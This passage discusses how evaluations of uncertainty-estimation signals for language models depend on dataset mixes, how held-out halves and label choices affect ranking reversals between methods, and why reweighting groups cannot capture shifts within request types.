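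Any such number still depends on the settings used to produce it. Averaged over the specimen's three mixes, confidence has the higher AUROC (0.74 against 0.72), while density has the higher PRR (0.48 against 0.41). *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* avoids choosing a mix by computing AUROC within each part of a benchmark and averaging the results. That would discard density's main strength, ranking wrong answers on shifted inputs behind right answers on in-domain ones.

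A second worry is that testing many mixes gives authors more results to choose from. Holding back half of the data is a good defence, because it lets them check whether a result found in one half also appears in the other. Movahhedrad and colleagues searched one half of the language-model data and found mixes that reversed 419 of the 595 comparisons between methods. At the same mixes, 390 of the 419 reversals also appeared in the other half.

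Testing on a held-out half doesn't protect against a convenient choice of labels, because both halves are labeled the same way. Of the 62 reversals in which the losing method had won every separate task, only 13 held up in the second half under all three ways of marking answers. The researchers also wrote their plan after the scores were public, which is weaker than committing to a plan before anyone has seen the data.

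The hardest objection to answer is that real inputs usually change gradually, while a pool of separate datasets has abrupt shifts, such as from news articles to chat dialogues. Authors can add intermediate groups, such as milder shifts or samples from successive months, and recalculate the result for any combination of them. This works when only the proportions of known request types change.

Reweighting the groups fails when the requests within a group change, for example when customers start to describe a familiar problem in new words. The accuracies and pair AUROCs then change too, and no weighting of the old groups can reproduce them. Usher-Smith and colleagues similarly warn that adjusting a medical test's results for how common a disease is corrects only part of the difference between two populations. The only remedy is to label new inputs and measure the signals again.
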